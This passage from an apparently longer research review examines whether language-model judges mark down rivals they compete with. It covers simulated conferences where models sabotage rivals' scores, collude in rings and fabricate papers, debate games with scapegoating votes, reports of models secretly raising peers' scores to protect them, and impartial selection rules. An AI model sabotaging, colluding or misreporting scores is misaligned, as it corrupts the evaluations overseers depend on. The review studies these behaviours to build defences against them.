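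Random assignment of reviewers protects against collusion because a paper usually doesn't go to its author's allies. A leaderboard on which every model grades every rival lacks this protection, however many models it includes, because all of a colluding model's allies grade its answers.

### Language models as the reviewers

Li and colleagues ran the language-model conferences with 50 agents in one area over 10 rounds. The versions that allowed collusion had two rings of five agents. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash or Qwen3.7-Flash made each decision in a separate call. The prompt gave the rules and explained that the papers under review compete with the reviewer's own. For each review, the model received the honest score, the other scores it was allowed to report, the last cutoff, and forecasts for its own papers.

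The models therefore didn't have to assess any papers. This makes the measurement unusually clean, because a reported score below the honest one cannot be a sincere mistake about quality or a difference in taste. The table gives the share of chances in which reviewers took the sabotage option:

| Model and submission rule | Conference without rings | Outside the rings | In a ring |
|---|---|---|---|
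| DeepSeek, fixed limit | 12.2% | 11.8% | 75.2% |
| DeepSeek, limit based on past scores | 19.9% | 19.7% | 79.5% |
| Qwen, fixed limit | 13.8% | 13.2% | 30.0% |
| Qwen, limit based on past scores | 9.8% | 11.2% | 32.4% |

Reviewers outside the rings behaved as if the rings did not exist, so the higher sabotage rates come from ring membership, not a general decline in honesty. In all ten DeepSeek conferences that allowed both options, every ring member sabotaged more often than every non-member who had at least five chances to do so.

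Both models responded weakly to the size of the reward. When limits depended on past scores, the calculating agents sabotaged six times as often, while DeepSeek's sabotage rate outside the rings rose from 12% to 20% and Qwen's fell slightly. The models may not have worked out how much they would gain from a false mark. Qwen averaged 8.2 out of 9 on a quiz about the rules, but as an author it asked for more papers or more money than the rules allowed in over half of its decisions.

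A model's honesty also differed between writing papers and reviewing them. DeepSeek fabricated fewer than 1% of its papers but marked rivals down at least 12% of the times it could. Qwen fabricated more than half of its papers, but in rings it sabotaged rivals far less than DeepSeek did. DeepSeek may have avoided fabrication because it was riskier than false scoring. Every reviewer of a fabricated paper could detect the fabrication, while a false score had only a 1% chance of being audited.

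### When only a member's own papers count

The prompt gave ring members a good reason to sabotage by telling them to maximise the acceptances of the whole ring. Li and colleagues then removed this reason by telling members to count only their own papers. DeepSeek members still took 39% of their chances to sabotage, compared with 12% for non-members. The Qwen rates were 26% and 15%. The gap between members and non-members was 44% of its original size for DeepSeek and 71% for Qwen. Calculating agents with the same goal showed no such gap, with members sabotaging 14% of the time and non-members 17%.

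Li and colleagues link the remaining gap to earlier findings that language models favour their own group and are hostile to outsiders. That explanation is plausible, but the prompts for members and non-members differed in more than membership. Members read that they belonged to an informal alliance, saw a list of their allies' papers, and could give those papers the top score. A model that reads about a secret pact may infer that the game calls for dishonest play. An experiment could separate the two explanations by putting reviewers in an openly declared team with no power to help one another.

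The members' treatment of their allies also suggests that they were playing the role the prompt gave them. They gave allies' papers the top score about 95% of the time they had the chance, and this rate hardly changed when only their own papers counted. This may have been a strategy to earn favours in return, since the prompt described a game that would probably continue. Still, a reviewer rewarded only for its own papers had less reason to favour allies than one also rewarded for their acceptances.

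### Why the accepted papers did not lose value

In the conferences run with DeepSeek, the total value of accepted papers rose when reviewers could sabotage, by 8% under the fixed limit and by 15% when limits depended on past scores. This is probably because authors submitted papers more often. The conference accepts a fixed share of submissions, so more submissions mean more accepted papers and usually a larger total value.

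The figures from Li and colleagues allow a check. Under the fixed limit, authors submitted nothing in 13% of their decisions in the honest version and in 7% when sabotage was allowed. The share of decisions that led to a submission thus rose from 87% to 93%, an increase of 7%. The same calculation for every version gives:

| Version | Submitted nothing (honest version → this version) | Implied change in submissions | Measured change in accepted value |
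|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage, fixed limit | 13% → 7% | +7% | +8.4% (± 3.9) |
| Collusion, fixed limit | 13% → 13% | 0% | 0.0% (± 1.7) |
| Both, fixed limit | 13% → 6% | +8% | +4.2% (± 7.5) |
| Sabotage, limit based on past scores | 28% → 16% | +17% | +15.3% (± 7.8) |
| Collusion, limit based on past scores | 28% → 30% | −3% | −3.2% (± 4.3) |
| Both, limit based on past scores | 28% → 13% | +21% | +17.5% (± 4.4) |

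The last two columns agree closely, although the calculation assumes that authors who submitted sent in the same number of papers, of the same quality, in every version. If that assumption holds, sabotage had little effect on the average value of an accepted paper, and the total rose because more papers were accepted.

The reason the authors submitted more is less certain. Sabotage lowers scores, and the cutoff falls too because the conference still accepts 27% of papers. The prompt gave authors the last cutoff and their chance of acceptance, so a lower cutoff may have encouraged them to submit.

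The sabotage can still do harm even though the total value of accepted papers is larger, because a good paper can lose its place to a worse one. A ranking of models is meant to put the right one first, so the drop in correlation between scores and quality is a better measure of damage there. Li and colleagues report this drop only for the calculating agents.

### What a menu can show

The experiment shows that two language models will sometimes choose to misreport a score they know, to a competitor's disadvantage, when the prompt sets out the choice. This is weaker than spontaneous sabotage because the models did not have to notice that they were competing, realise that a low mark could help them, or think of giving one. With an ordinary judging prompt, they would have to do all three.

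A model may also see a listed option as a legitimate move. Bluffing in poker, for example, does not show that a player tends to lie outside the game. Li and colleagues told reviewers that they "may" report the lower score but that an audit would punish it, so a model could reasonably conclude that the rules allowed sabotage or that they forbade it. The prompt's wording could matter a great deal, as it did for the students whose instructions included the word "sabotage". Li and colleagues list testing other wordings as future work.

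A more serious gap is that no reviewer had the option to mark a paper down when doing so could not benefit the reviewer. The honest version left the option out. Some students in Bonn and Erfurt paid to harm rivals even when there was no prize to win, and models might also occasionally pick a harmful option for no reason. Such behaviour could explain part of the 10–20% among reviewers outside rings. The ring results are more convincing here because members and non-members had the same option and used it at very different rates.

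In other ways, the design may understate the problem. The prompt put the honest score next to the false one, which made the lie explicit. A judge reading an essay has no honest score to compare against, so it could lower a rival's score by a point and give a plausible reason. Li and colleagues also tested only two models, both with limited room to reason. A more capable model might be better at recognizing when a false score would help it, or less willing to give one.

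### Votes in debates and elimination games

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) gave models a reason to harm one another without listing any way to do it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 wrote competing essays or research proposals over several rounds. The researchers told the models that the contest would have a single winner and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". In one version, each model also voted for the worst of the other proposals, and the majority vote decided which model was eliminated.

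Another language model read the explanations that came with the votes and looked for scapegoating, which Ma and colleagues define as deliberately criticising an opponent to save oneself. The average scapegoating score rose from 0.08 in the first round to 0.42 in the third for essays, and from 0.04 to 0.48 for research proposals. Open statements of a desire to win rose even more.

These figures reflect one model's interpretation of how the explanations were worded, and don't show that any vote was dishonest. The survival figures also imply that one model left in each round, which would leave only two by the third, each able to vote only against the other. Any explanation given then would sound more like self-defence.

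The votes mostly went against the models with weaker reputations. Claude Opus 4 usually left first and Grok 4 second, which matches their order on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on human votes. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the models judged mainly on quality. It also counts against a long-term strategy, since a model playing to be the last one left should have tried to remove o3 or Gemini early. But naming the weakest proposal is also the safest way to survive a single round, so a model judging honestly and one trying to avoid elimination could cast the same vote.

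Agent Island, the *Survivor*-style game, provides far more votes, since Murphy ran 999 seven-player games with 49 models. In the elimination rounds, a player's vote directly improves its own chances, and some players openly give tactical reasons for their votes. In one published game, a player decided to remove the opponent that held together a group hostile to its main ally. Three others voted against that ally, and each claimed to be judging the speeches by a consistent standard.

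GPT-5.5, the best model, won 68 of its 152 games (45%), when an average player would win one in seven. It should have struggled to win if the other players had mainly tried to remove the strongest competitor. Its win rate is also far from the equal chances that contest theory predicts under some conditions. The other players may not have recognised GPT-5.5 as the main threat in time. It may also have talked them out of voting against it, which neither a worker in Münster's model nor an anonymous answer on a leaderboard can do.

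Murphy also tested whether eliminated players favoured their own company's finalist in the final vote, using games whose two finalists came from different companies. After allowing for how popular each company's finalists were in general, a finalist was 8.3 percentage points more likely to get the vote of a model from the same company (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 11.8). The preference was 15.7 points for OpenAI, 10.4 for Google, 7.5 for xAI and 3.7 for Anthropic, though only OpenAI's figure was clearly different from zero on its own.

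These voters had already lost, so their preference cannot be sabotage for personal gain. Deliberate loyalty to a company is also unlikely, because the players' names were anonymised and a voter could only have guessed a finalist's company from its style. The voters may have found arguments in a familiar style more persuasive, much as LLM judges favour related models. Or models from the same company may have got on better in the private conversations earlier in the game and rewarded their allies at the end.

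Murphy found a preference of 8.3 points among voters who had nothing left to gain. The same preference among players who could still win would therefore not by itself show strategic voting, such as an alliance against outsiders.

Murphy gave the models no explicit reward for winning, while Li et al. and Ma et al. only described rewards and punishments in a prompt. No model in these experiments actually gained or lost anything from the marks it gave. Training that rewarded or punished models based on those marks could lead to different behavior.

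### Training models to beat the rivals they grade

No published study appears to have trained a model with a reward that depends on beating models it also grades. Such training would have to raise the model's reward when its rivals' scores fell, and reinforce the grades it gave them as well as its own answers. Existing methods do at most one of these.

*SPARTA ALIGNMENT* (Jiang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest setup, in which ten versions of a small Qwen model compete and judge each other. For each request, two models answer and the other eight score both answers. The winner gains reputation and the loser loses it, and models with higher reputations have more influence when they judge later contests. After 1,000 requests, all ten models train on the pairs of answers, learning to write more like the winning answers and less like the losing ones.

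A judge in this system could benefit from marking down a strong rival, because the rival's loss of reputation would give the judge a larger share of the influence. But the training does not reward this, because only the duelling answers enter the training data and every model, including the loser, learns from the same winning answers. Jiang and colleagues report that their method beat the others they compared it with on 10 of 12 tests, but they do not report a test for strategic marking. Reputation was only weakly correlated with performance (0.21 on average), so influence over the verdicts did not always go to the best models.

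*Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that comes a step closer, since in one version the peers' scores are the reward. Each model writes several answers to a request, its peers score them, and the model learns to prefer the answers that scored best. A judge's low marks can therefore affect how a rival develops, but they do not raise the judge's own reward. Taking two points off all of a rival's answers would also have no effect, because the training method, GRPO, compares each answer with the average of the same model's other answers, so an equal deduction cancels out.

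Two related methods also don't reward a model for beating a peer. In *Improving Large Vision and Language Models* (2025), models score each other's answers between 0 and 1, and the average score serves as the reward. In *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025), one component writes questions, another answers them and a third judges both. The judge's own reward depends on whether its reply contains exactly one readable score, not on whether that score is high or low.

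The reverse case, a rank-based reward without peer grading, comes from Beliaev (2026), in *Agon*. Two models take turns: one drafts a solution to a problem, and the other reads it, without the final answer, before solving the same problem. Leaving aside a small bonus for correct formatting, the second model's reward is

R = 2c + c(1 − d)

where c is 1 if its own answer is correct and 0 if not, and d is the same for the draft. It earns 3 points if it is right and its rival is wrong, 2 if both are right, and nothing if it is wrong. A rival's failure is therefore worth an extra point, but an automatic check of the final answer decides who is right, so neither model can lower the other's score by judging it harshly. A drafter could in principle mislead its rival with a bad solution, but Beliaev rewards the drafter only for its own correct and properly formatted answers. On hard mathematics problems,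 models trained with the extra point did better than models trained to cooperate.

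## Can high stakes make a model judge more lenient instead?

A low mark can harm the model that receives it, even if the judge gains nothing. In one experiment, three judges became slightly more lenient when the prompt mentioned such harm, mostly on one of two sets of safety questions. These judges were not competing with the models they judged, so the result does not contradict the evidence of sabotage. But it makes sabotage harder to measure, because a prompt that explains the stakes may make a judge more lenient toward a rival while also giving it a reason to mark the rival down.

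### A notice about the judged model's future

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave judges the same 1,520 answers under different prompts. The questions came from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, and from MT-Bench, a set of 80 general questions. The answers for each benchmark were split equally between good answers, subtly harmful or misleading ones, refusals, and openly harmful ones. One subtly harmful answer explained how household chemicals react with each other but left out the safety advice.

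Three judges, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, labelled every answer safe or unsafe under four prompts, making 18,240 judgments in total. The neutral prompt told the judge only that it was a helpful assistant. The other three added a short notice about the evaluation, with one sentence about what would happen to the judged models. Low scores would lead to retraining in one version and to permanent shutdown in another. In the third, high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

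The two safety benchmarks give 72 comparisons with the neutral prompt. Gupta and colleagues report that the share of unsafe verdicts fell or stayed the same in 58 of them, though their detailed results add up to 56. The largest fall was on subtly harmful HarmBench answers, where DeepSeek-R1 called 33.1% unsafe under the neutral prompt and 23.3% when the notice promised deployment, a difference of about 15 answers in 150.

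The detailed results also show that the two benchmarks differ:

| Change in the share of unsafe verdicts | HarmBench | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with a fall | 30 | 16 |
| Comparisons with no change | 3 | 7 |
| Comparisons with a rise | 3 | 13 |
| Average change (percentage points) | −2.7 | −0.5 |

Gupta and colleagues calculate that so many lenient results would arise by chance less than one time in a thousand. They count "no change" as lenient and treat the 72 comparisons as independent, although the comparisons reuse the same answers, judges and neutral verdicts. The evidence for leniency is good on HarmBench but weak on WildGuard, where falls barely outnumber rises.

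Some of the leniency was an improvement, because an unsafe verdict on a good answer or a refusal is a false alarm. The leniency is worrying for the subtly harmful HarmBench answers, where the unsafe rate fell in all nine comparisons, by an average of 5.9 points. On MT-Bench, which is not among the 72 comparisons, DeepSeek-V3's unsafe rate for flawed answers fell further, from 73.8% to 61.3%, under the promise of deployment. But the same judge became stricter towards refusals under all three notices.

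### Why the promise of deployment had the same effect

Gupta and colleagues expected the promise of deployment to make judges stricter, since approving a harmful model could expose millions of people to it. They suggest that training on human approval has made models agreeable, so any mention of serious consequences leads them to avoid harsh verdicts.

On HarmBench, the threat of shutdown had the weakest effect, lowering the unsafe rate by 2.0 points on average, compared with 3.2 for retraining and 2.8 for deployment. This counts against the explanation that the judge favoured the other model's interests. Such a judge would also be lenient under all three notices, because a good verdict helps the judged model avoid retraining or shutdown, or earn deployment, but the threat of shutdown should then have had the strongest effect.

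A simpler explanation is that the notice changed the verdicts regardless of its content. The experiment cannot rule this out because the neutral prompt contained no notice. A notice that the scores had no consequences would test this explanation. A notice that high-scoring models will be shut down would also be useful, because a judge that wanted to protect the other model would then have to mark it down, while an agreeable judge would still be lenient.

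*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, gives other evidence that models protect each other. It describes models acting against their instructions to keep another model running. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, this sometimes included raising the other model's score. A replication, *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, found similar protection for a human employee facing dismissal, so the behavior probably doesn't come from loyalty to AI in particular.

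### What a keyword search can show about reasoning

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Gupta and colleagues searched this reasoning for terms such as "retrain", "shut down", "millions of users" and "my verdict will", and found none in 4,560 judgments made under the three notices. They concluded that the bias was entirely implicit and that reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal it.

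The search supports only the narrower claim that the listed phrases did not appear. Even that is a little surprising, because the list included ordinary words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently", and some of these should turn up by chance among thousands of passages about dangerous requests. Running the search on passages known to mention the stakes would show whether it works.

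Keyword searches can find such mentions in other settings. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) studied 10,276 cases in which a hint in the prompt had changed a model's answer. For the full-size DeepSeek-R1, a keyword search found the hint in the reasoning 91.6% of the time. However, those hints pointed to a particular answer, which gave the model more reason to discuss them. The result also depended on the method: across 12 models, the share of cases counted as acknowledging the hint was 74.4% with a keyword search, 82.6% with a search backed up by a panel of language models, and 69.7% with a single language-model judge.

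*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) points out that a model may mention a hint only to reject it. A judge may also be influenced by a notice that it never mentions. Young looked only at cases where the hint had changed the answer, whereas Gupta and colleagues counted every judgment, including the many in which the notice made no difference and there was no influence to mention. A judge's failure to mention the stakes would be more informative in cases where the verdict changed.

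### Judges that approve too much anyway

Many judges are lenient even when nobody mentions consequences. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models check feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Measured against human experts' judgments, the models typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked high because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with exactly those rates would be right about 91% of the time, and one that approved everything would be right about 92.5% of the time.

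Newer models make the same kind of error on some tasks. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models check each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. On questions with images, GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4% of correct answers and 40.2% of wrong ones. If a contestant answers a share θ of the questions correctly, and the judge accepts a share s of correct answers and a share α of wrong ones, the share it accepts overall is

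q = sθ + α(1 − θ)

Suppose one contestant is right 60% of the time and another 40%. A judge with GPT-5.5's rates would accept 66.7% of the first contestant's answers and 57.9% of the second's. The real lead of 20 points shrinks to about 9, because the formula multiplies it by s − α. Over-approval makes sabotage easier because a dishonest judge has a smaller lead to overcome.

Models can also be too strict. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 recent models write programs to check the work of AI agents. The programs accepted only 21% to 70% of valid solutions, depending on the model, but rejected at least 79% of invalid ones. Writing a checking program is a different task from giving a verdict, so a model that writes strict programs could still give lenient verdicts.

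Results in peer review are mixed too. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), human reviewers gave ICLR papers an average score of 4.3, while a GPT model gave 6.8 and Llama and Qwen models gave 7.9. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), two models shown only the text gave every group of manuscripts an average of 7.0 to 7.2, while human averages ranged from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances. But *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that OpenAI and Claude models scored rejected papers much as people did and gave the best papers lower scores than people did. These models used too little of the scale, which is different from being lenient.

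### Other answers and earlier scores

A judge's ratings also depend on what else is in its prompt. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six judges rate the same answers from 1 to 5, with and without six other responses to the same question, which the prompt attributed to named people. Compared with its ratings without these responses, Mistral 7B tended to give higher ratings when all six responses were correct and lower ratings when all six were wrong. Four other judges, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 mini, did the opposite. For the four open-weight judges, the direction of the effect stayed the same when the researchers excluded ratings of answers from a judge's own model family, so self-preference does not explain it.

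Seeing an earlier score can make a model judge harsher. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight model judges score the same 20 texts from 0 to 5 under different conditions. The judges had nothing to gain from their scores. In one condition, a note described the text as a revision and gave it a randomly chosen earlier score below 4. Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores with this note, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by an average of 0.71 points.

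If an experimenter tells a judge that it is in a contest by showing it the rivals' answers or the current standings, the marks it gives may change for reasons unrelated to winning.

### How leniency can hide downgrading

Suppose a rival's answer and an outsider's answer both deserve a 6, and a lenient judge gives each an 8 when nothing depends on the marks. If the judge then takes a point off the rival to improve its own place, the rival gets a 7 and the outsider still gets an 8. The judge would look generous compared with human graders, because even the 7 is more than the answer deserves. The downgrading is visible only when the rival's mark is compared with the outsider's.

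Leniency that the stakes themselves produce is harder to deal with. The earlier formula for a rival's score subtracted honest underrating, H, and the amount taken off for gain, G. It now needs another term, L, for whatever the judge adds because a low mark would harm the rival:

rival's score = Q(rival) − H − G + L

In most contests, the judge's possible gain from sabotage (G) comes with a possible loss for the rival (L). The reviewers simulated by Li and colleagues sometimes chose sabotage, but they could gain from it only by putting a competitor's paper at risk. If they were reluctant to harm a competitor, they might have sabotaged more often when the competitor had nothing to lose.

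### Varying the two stakes separately

An experiment can separate G from L by changing the judge's stake and the rival's stake independently. For example, the average marks for a fixed set of answers might be:

| | A low mark does the rival no harm | A low mark leads to the rival's shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| The judge gains nothing | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| The judge gains by finishing ahead | 5.0 | 6.5 |

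The judge takes off one point when it stands to gain (G = 1) and adds one and a half when the rival is at risk (L = 1.5). A researcher who compared only the top-left and bottom-right cells would see marks rise by half a point and find no sign of sabotage. Comparing the two rows within either column shows the one-point deduction.

The two effects might also interact. If the bottom-right mark were 7.5, the judge would be marking the rival down only when this did the rival no harm. Estimating this interaction means combining four averages instead of two, so if the averages have equal and independent errors, the researcher needs about twice as many answers for the same precision.

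Each cell needs a believable scenario. The prompt could give only the judge a stake by ranking it against a model whose developer has already withdrawn it. It could give only the other model a stake by putting the judge outside the contest, as Gupta and colleagues did. In the bottom-right cell, the judge should gain exactly what it gains in the bottom-left cell and face no threat of shutdown itself, because that threat would raise its own stake as well as the rival's.

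All four prompts should contain a notice of similar length and tone, show the same other answers, and leave out earlier scores. As in the envelope experiment, the prompts in the top row should also mention a contest, but one in which the judge's marks do not count towards its own place. The judge should choose its own marks rather than pick from a menu that includes a false one.

Experimenters should include some answers from outside the contest and assign the labels "rival" and "outsider" at random, so that the same text appears under both. A general change in leniency would then shift scores under both labels, while marking down rivals to gain an advantage would lower scores only under the "rival" label.

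Including answers known to be right or wrong would also help. A judge with something to gain may simply read a rival's work more carefully and find real mistakes, which would lower the marks it gives wrong answers. If it also starts rejecting correct answers labeled as the rival's, but still accepts the same answers from an outsider, greater care cannot explain the difference.

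## Can a selection rule remove the incentive altogether?

An organiser can pick winners using a rule that prevents a contestant's marks from affecting its own chance of winning. A contestant that cares only about winning then has no reason to mark a rival down. The drawbacks are that the best contestant sometimes loses and that the protection fails when two contestants work together. Economists and computer scientists have developed such rules since the late 2000s, mainly for committees, prizes and peer review.

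### What makes a rule impartial

A selection rule turns the contestants' marks for each other into one or more winners, sometimes with the help of a random draw. Suppose row i of a table W holds the marks that contestant i gives, and pᵢ(W) is the probability that i wins. The rule is an impartial mechanism if, for every contestant i,

pᵢ(W) = pᵢ(W′)

whenever W and W′ differ only in row i. In other words, i can rewrite all its marks without changing its own chance. Cembrano, Klimm and Merino (2024), in *Impartial Selection Under Combinatorial Constraints*, define impartiality for numerical scores in this way. Most other work uses nominations, which amount to a mark of 1 for each rival a contestant supports and 0 for the rest.

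Choosing the model with the highest average is not impartial, even under self-exclusion. In the earlier example with four models, A overtook B by lowering its score for B by 2 points. If the other two models had lower averages, A raised its probability of winning from 0 to 1 by changing only the scores it gave. Picking the contestant with the most nominations has the same flaw. *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection* (Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm, 2023) describes two contestants who share the lead and have nominated each other. Either can take the lead alone by nominating someone else.

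### Why the rule needs a random draw

A selection rule without randomness cannot be both impartial and sensible. Suppose A and B nominate each other, and nobody else nominates anyone. Only one contestant can win, so at least one of them loses, say B. If B withdraws its nomination of A, impartiality means that B still loses. But B now has the only nomination, so the winner has none. This argument comes from *Sum of Us* (Alon, Fischer and colleagues, 2009).

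The argument relies on B being able to abstain, but making nominations compulsory helps only a little. Ron Holzman and Hervé Moulin studied contests in which everyone must name exactly one rival. They proved, as Cembrano and colleagues explain, that any impartial rule without a random draw must sometimes pick a contestant with no nominations or pass over one whom everybody else nominated. With n contestants, such a rule can guarantee the winner at most 1/(n − 1) as many nominations as the most-nominated contestant has.

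Selecting more winners does not help either, if the number is fixed in advance and judges may abstain. Alon and colleagues proved that even a rule that selects all but one contestant will sometimes leave out the only contestant with a nomination. Suppose a rule for k winners never did this. When nobody nominates anyone, the rule leaves out at least one contestant, Z. Consider the 2ⁿ⁻¹ situations in which Z abstains and each of the other n − 1 contestants either nominates Z or abstains. Z wins in all but one of these, an odd number. Every other contestant wins an even number of times, because the situations form pairs that differ only in that contestant's own nomination, which cannot affect whether it wins. The total number of wins is therefore odd. But the total is also k × 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is even, so no such rule exists.

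Alon and colleagues apply the result to a variant of *Survivor*, the show that inspired Agent Island. In this variant, each player may name one other player they trust. If chance plays no part, and the rules never eliminate a player who is the only one named, some player can sometimes escape elimination by lying.

### Two groups that judge only each other

Alon and colleagues solved the problem with random groups. For a single winner, their rule has four steps:

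1. Toss a coin for each contestant to put it in one of two groups.
2. Ignore all nominations within a group.
3. Toss a coin to decide which group will supply the winner.
4. Choose the contestant in that group with the most nominations from the other group.

A contestant in the group that supplies the winner has no say in the result, and a contestant in the other group cannot win. Knowing the groups in advance would not help anyone cheat.

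Researchers rate such rules by their worst case, comparing the winner's average number of nominations over the random draws with the number the leader gets. The two-group rule guarantees that the winner has, on average, at least a quarter as many nominations as the leader. Half the time, the leader is in the group that supplies the winner. When it is, on average half of its nominations come from the other group, and the winner must have at least as many nominations from that group as the leader does. Cembrano, Klimm and Merino showed that the same guarantee holds for numerical scores.

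The worst case is a contest with only one nomination. The nominated contestant wins only if it is in the right group and its supporter is in the other, which happens about a quarter of the time. In *Optimal Impartial Selection*, Fischer and Klimm (2013) showed that the guarantee improves as the leader gets more support, to at least 3/8 with two nominations and about 0.44 with ten.

### Six models in two groups

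Suppose six models compete for two equal prizes, and every honest judge would give A a 9, B an 8, C a 7, D a 6, E a 5 and F a 4. The organiser divides them at random into two groups of three. Each model scores only the other group, and the model with the highest average in each group wins a prize. Say the draw puts A, B and F together:

| Model | Group | Average from the other group | Average if B gives C a 0 |
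|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| B | 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| F | 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| C | 2 | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| D | 2 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| E | 2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

If everyone is honest, A and C win. B is better than C but loses because it is in the same group as A. If B gives C a 0, D wins instead of C, but B is still a point behind A. B can't change its own result with the marks it gives, because they all go to the other group. The same is true of every other model.

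Four of the ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three put A and B together, so that B loses to A. C wins the other group in three of those four, and D wins it in the fourth, where C is also with A and B. Across all ten divisions, the honest marks of the two winners add up to 16.5 on average, compared with 17 for A and B. The typical loss is therefore much smaller than the guarantee of a quarter allows. If there is one prize and a coin toss decides which group supplies the winner, A wins 50% of the time, B 30%, C 15% and D 5%.

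Replacing that coin toss with a final between the two group winners would bring back the incentive. If the higher average won the final, C could win by giving A and B a 0, which would lower their averages to 6 and 5.3, below C's 7. If an outside judge decided the final, A could still knock C out of the other group to face a weaker opponent, as in the contest with two semi-finals.

Drawing new groups for every question and adding up the results would even out the luck, but it would bring back the incentive. On some questions A and B would be in different groups, and A could lower B's total by marking B down. The groups therefore have to stay the same for the whole contest.

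### Considering contestants one at a time

With a single winner, the two-group rule uses only about a quarter of the nominations. Fischer and Klimm's permutation mechanism can use more of them. It puts the contestants in a random order and makes the first one the provisional winner, with a count of zero. For each later contestant, the organiser counts the nominations from everyone earlier in the order except the provisional winner. If this count is at least as high as the provisional winner's, the contestant becomes the new provisional winner, and any nomination it received from the previous one is added to its count. The last provisional winner wins the contest.

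The rule is impartial because a contestant's nominations count only once that contestant can no longer win. Suppose A, C and D nominate B, and B nominates A. In the order C, B, D, A, C starts as the provisional winner. B has no countable nominations yet, but zero is enough to replace C, and C's nomination then gives B a count of one. D has no nominations, and the organiser ignores B's nomination of A while B is the provisional winner, so neither can match B's count and B wins.

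In the order B, A, C, D, however, A replaces B immediately and then gets credit for B's nomination. C and D cannot match A's count of one, so A wins with one nomination although B has three. In this example, B loses only when it comes first, so it wins three times out of four.

When judges may abstain, the permutation mechanism guarantees the winner half as many nominations as the leader, and no impartial rule can guarantee more. To see why, suppose again that A and B nominate each other and nobody else nominates anyone. At least one of them, say A, wins with probability at most one half. If A withdraws its nomination of B, A's chance of winning stays the same, but A is now the only contestant with a nomination.

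Compulsory nominations allow better guarantees:

| Rule for a single winner | Judges may abstain or name several rivals | Every judge names exactly one rival |
|---|---|---|
| Any impartial rule without a random draw | 0 | at most 1/(n − 1) |
| Random two-group rule | 1/4 | at least 3/8 |
| Permutation mechanism | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Best rule known | 1/2 | about 0.669 |
| Limit for any impartial rule | 1/2 | about 0.724 |

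The 2/3 figure and the two below it come from *Improved Bounds for Single-Nomination Impartial Selection*. The limit of 0.724 applies to rules that must work for any number of contestants. Fischer and Klimm showed that when judges must name at least one rival but may name more, the permutation mechanism guarantees at least 7/12 and no impartial rule can guarantee more than 3/4.

An LLM judge that gives every rival a 0 has in effect abstained, so the middle column is the safer guide for a score-based leaderboard. An organiser who makes each judge name the best rival can rely on the last column. Another rule, by Nicolas Bousquet, Sergey Norin and Adrian Vetta, comes close to a perfect result when the leader has very many nominations, but this is little help on a leaderboard with six or twelve models.

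An outside prediction of the winner can also help. Cembrano, Fischer and Klimm (2025), in *Impartial Selection with Predictions*, suggest getting one from an expert or from a language model that is not taking part. Their examples include proposals for AI systems to vote on destroying any system they consider misaligned, where a system at risk is unlikely to vote honestly. If every judge names one rival, the organiser can put the predicted winner last in the permutation mechanism's order, so that almost all its nominations count. The selected model then has as many nominations as any other if the prediction is right, and on average at least half as many as the most-nominated model if it is wrong. If judges may abstain, raising the guarantee for right predictions lowers it by the same amount for wrong ones. For example, a rule that guarantees three-quarters of the highest number of nominations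 with a right prediction can guarantee only a quarter with a wrong one.

### Choosing several winners

With k winners, the simplest method is to take an equal number from each group. Alon and colleagues showed that two groups guarantee a quarter of the best possible total. With more groups, fewer nominations fall within a group, where they don't count. If the number of groups is about the cube root of k, the guarantee approaches the best possible total as k grows.

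Taking equal numbers is wasteful when one group is much stronger than the others. Exact Dollar Partition, which Aziz, Lev and colleagues (2019), in *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment*, designed, gives stronger groups more places. Each contestant scores some contestants outside its own group, and the organiser rescales these scores to add up to 1. A group's share, x, is the total its members receive divided by the number of contestants, and its quota is

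s = x × k

Quotas are rarely whole numbers, so a random draw rounds each one up or down, giving every group its exact quota on average. The highest-scoring members of each group then fill its places.

In one example, Aziz and colleagues choose five winners from eight contestants in four groups of two. The groups' quotas are 1.22, 1.22, 1.02 and 1.55. Three groups therefore get one place each and one group gets two, most often the group with the quota of 1.55.

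The rescaling keeps the rule impartial. Each contestant hands out exactly one point, all of it to other groups. It can move support from one rival group to another, but it cannot increase its own group's share by reducing the rival groups' combined total. It also cannot affect its own place within its group.

The method needs at least three groups to be useful. With two, all of one group's points must go to the other, so the quotas depend only on the size of the groups. Rescaling also discards information, because a judge that rates all the answers it sees as excellent gives the same total as one that rates them all as poor.

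In simulations by Aziz and colleagues, their rule picked more of the truly best contestants than other impartial rules did. They do not offer a worst-case guarantee like those for rules that pick a single winner.

### Letting the number of winners vary

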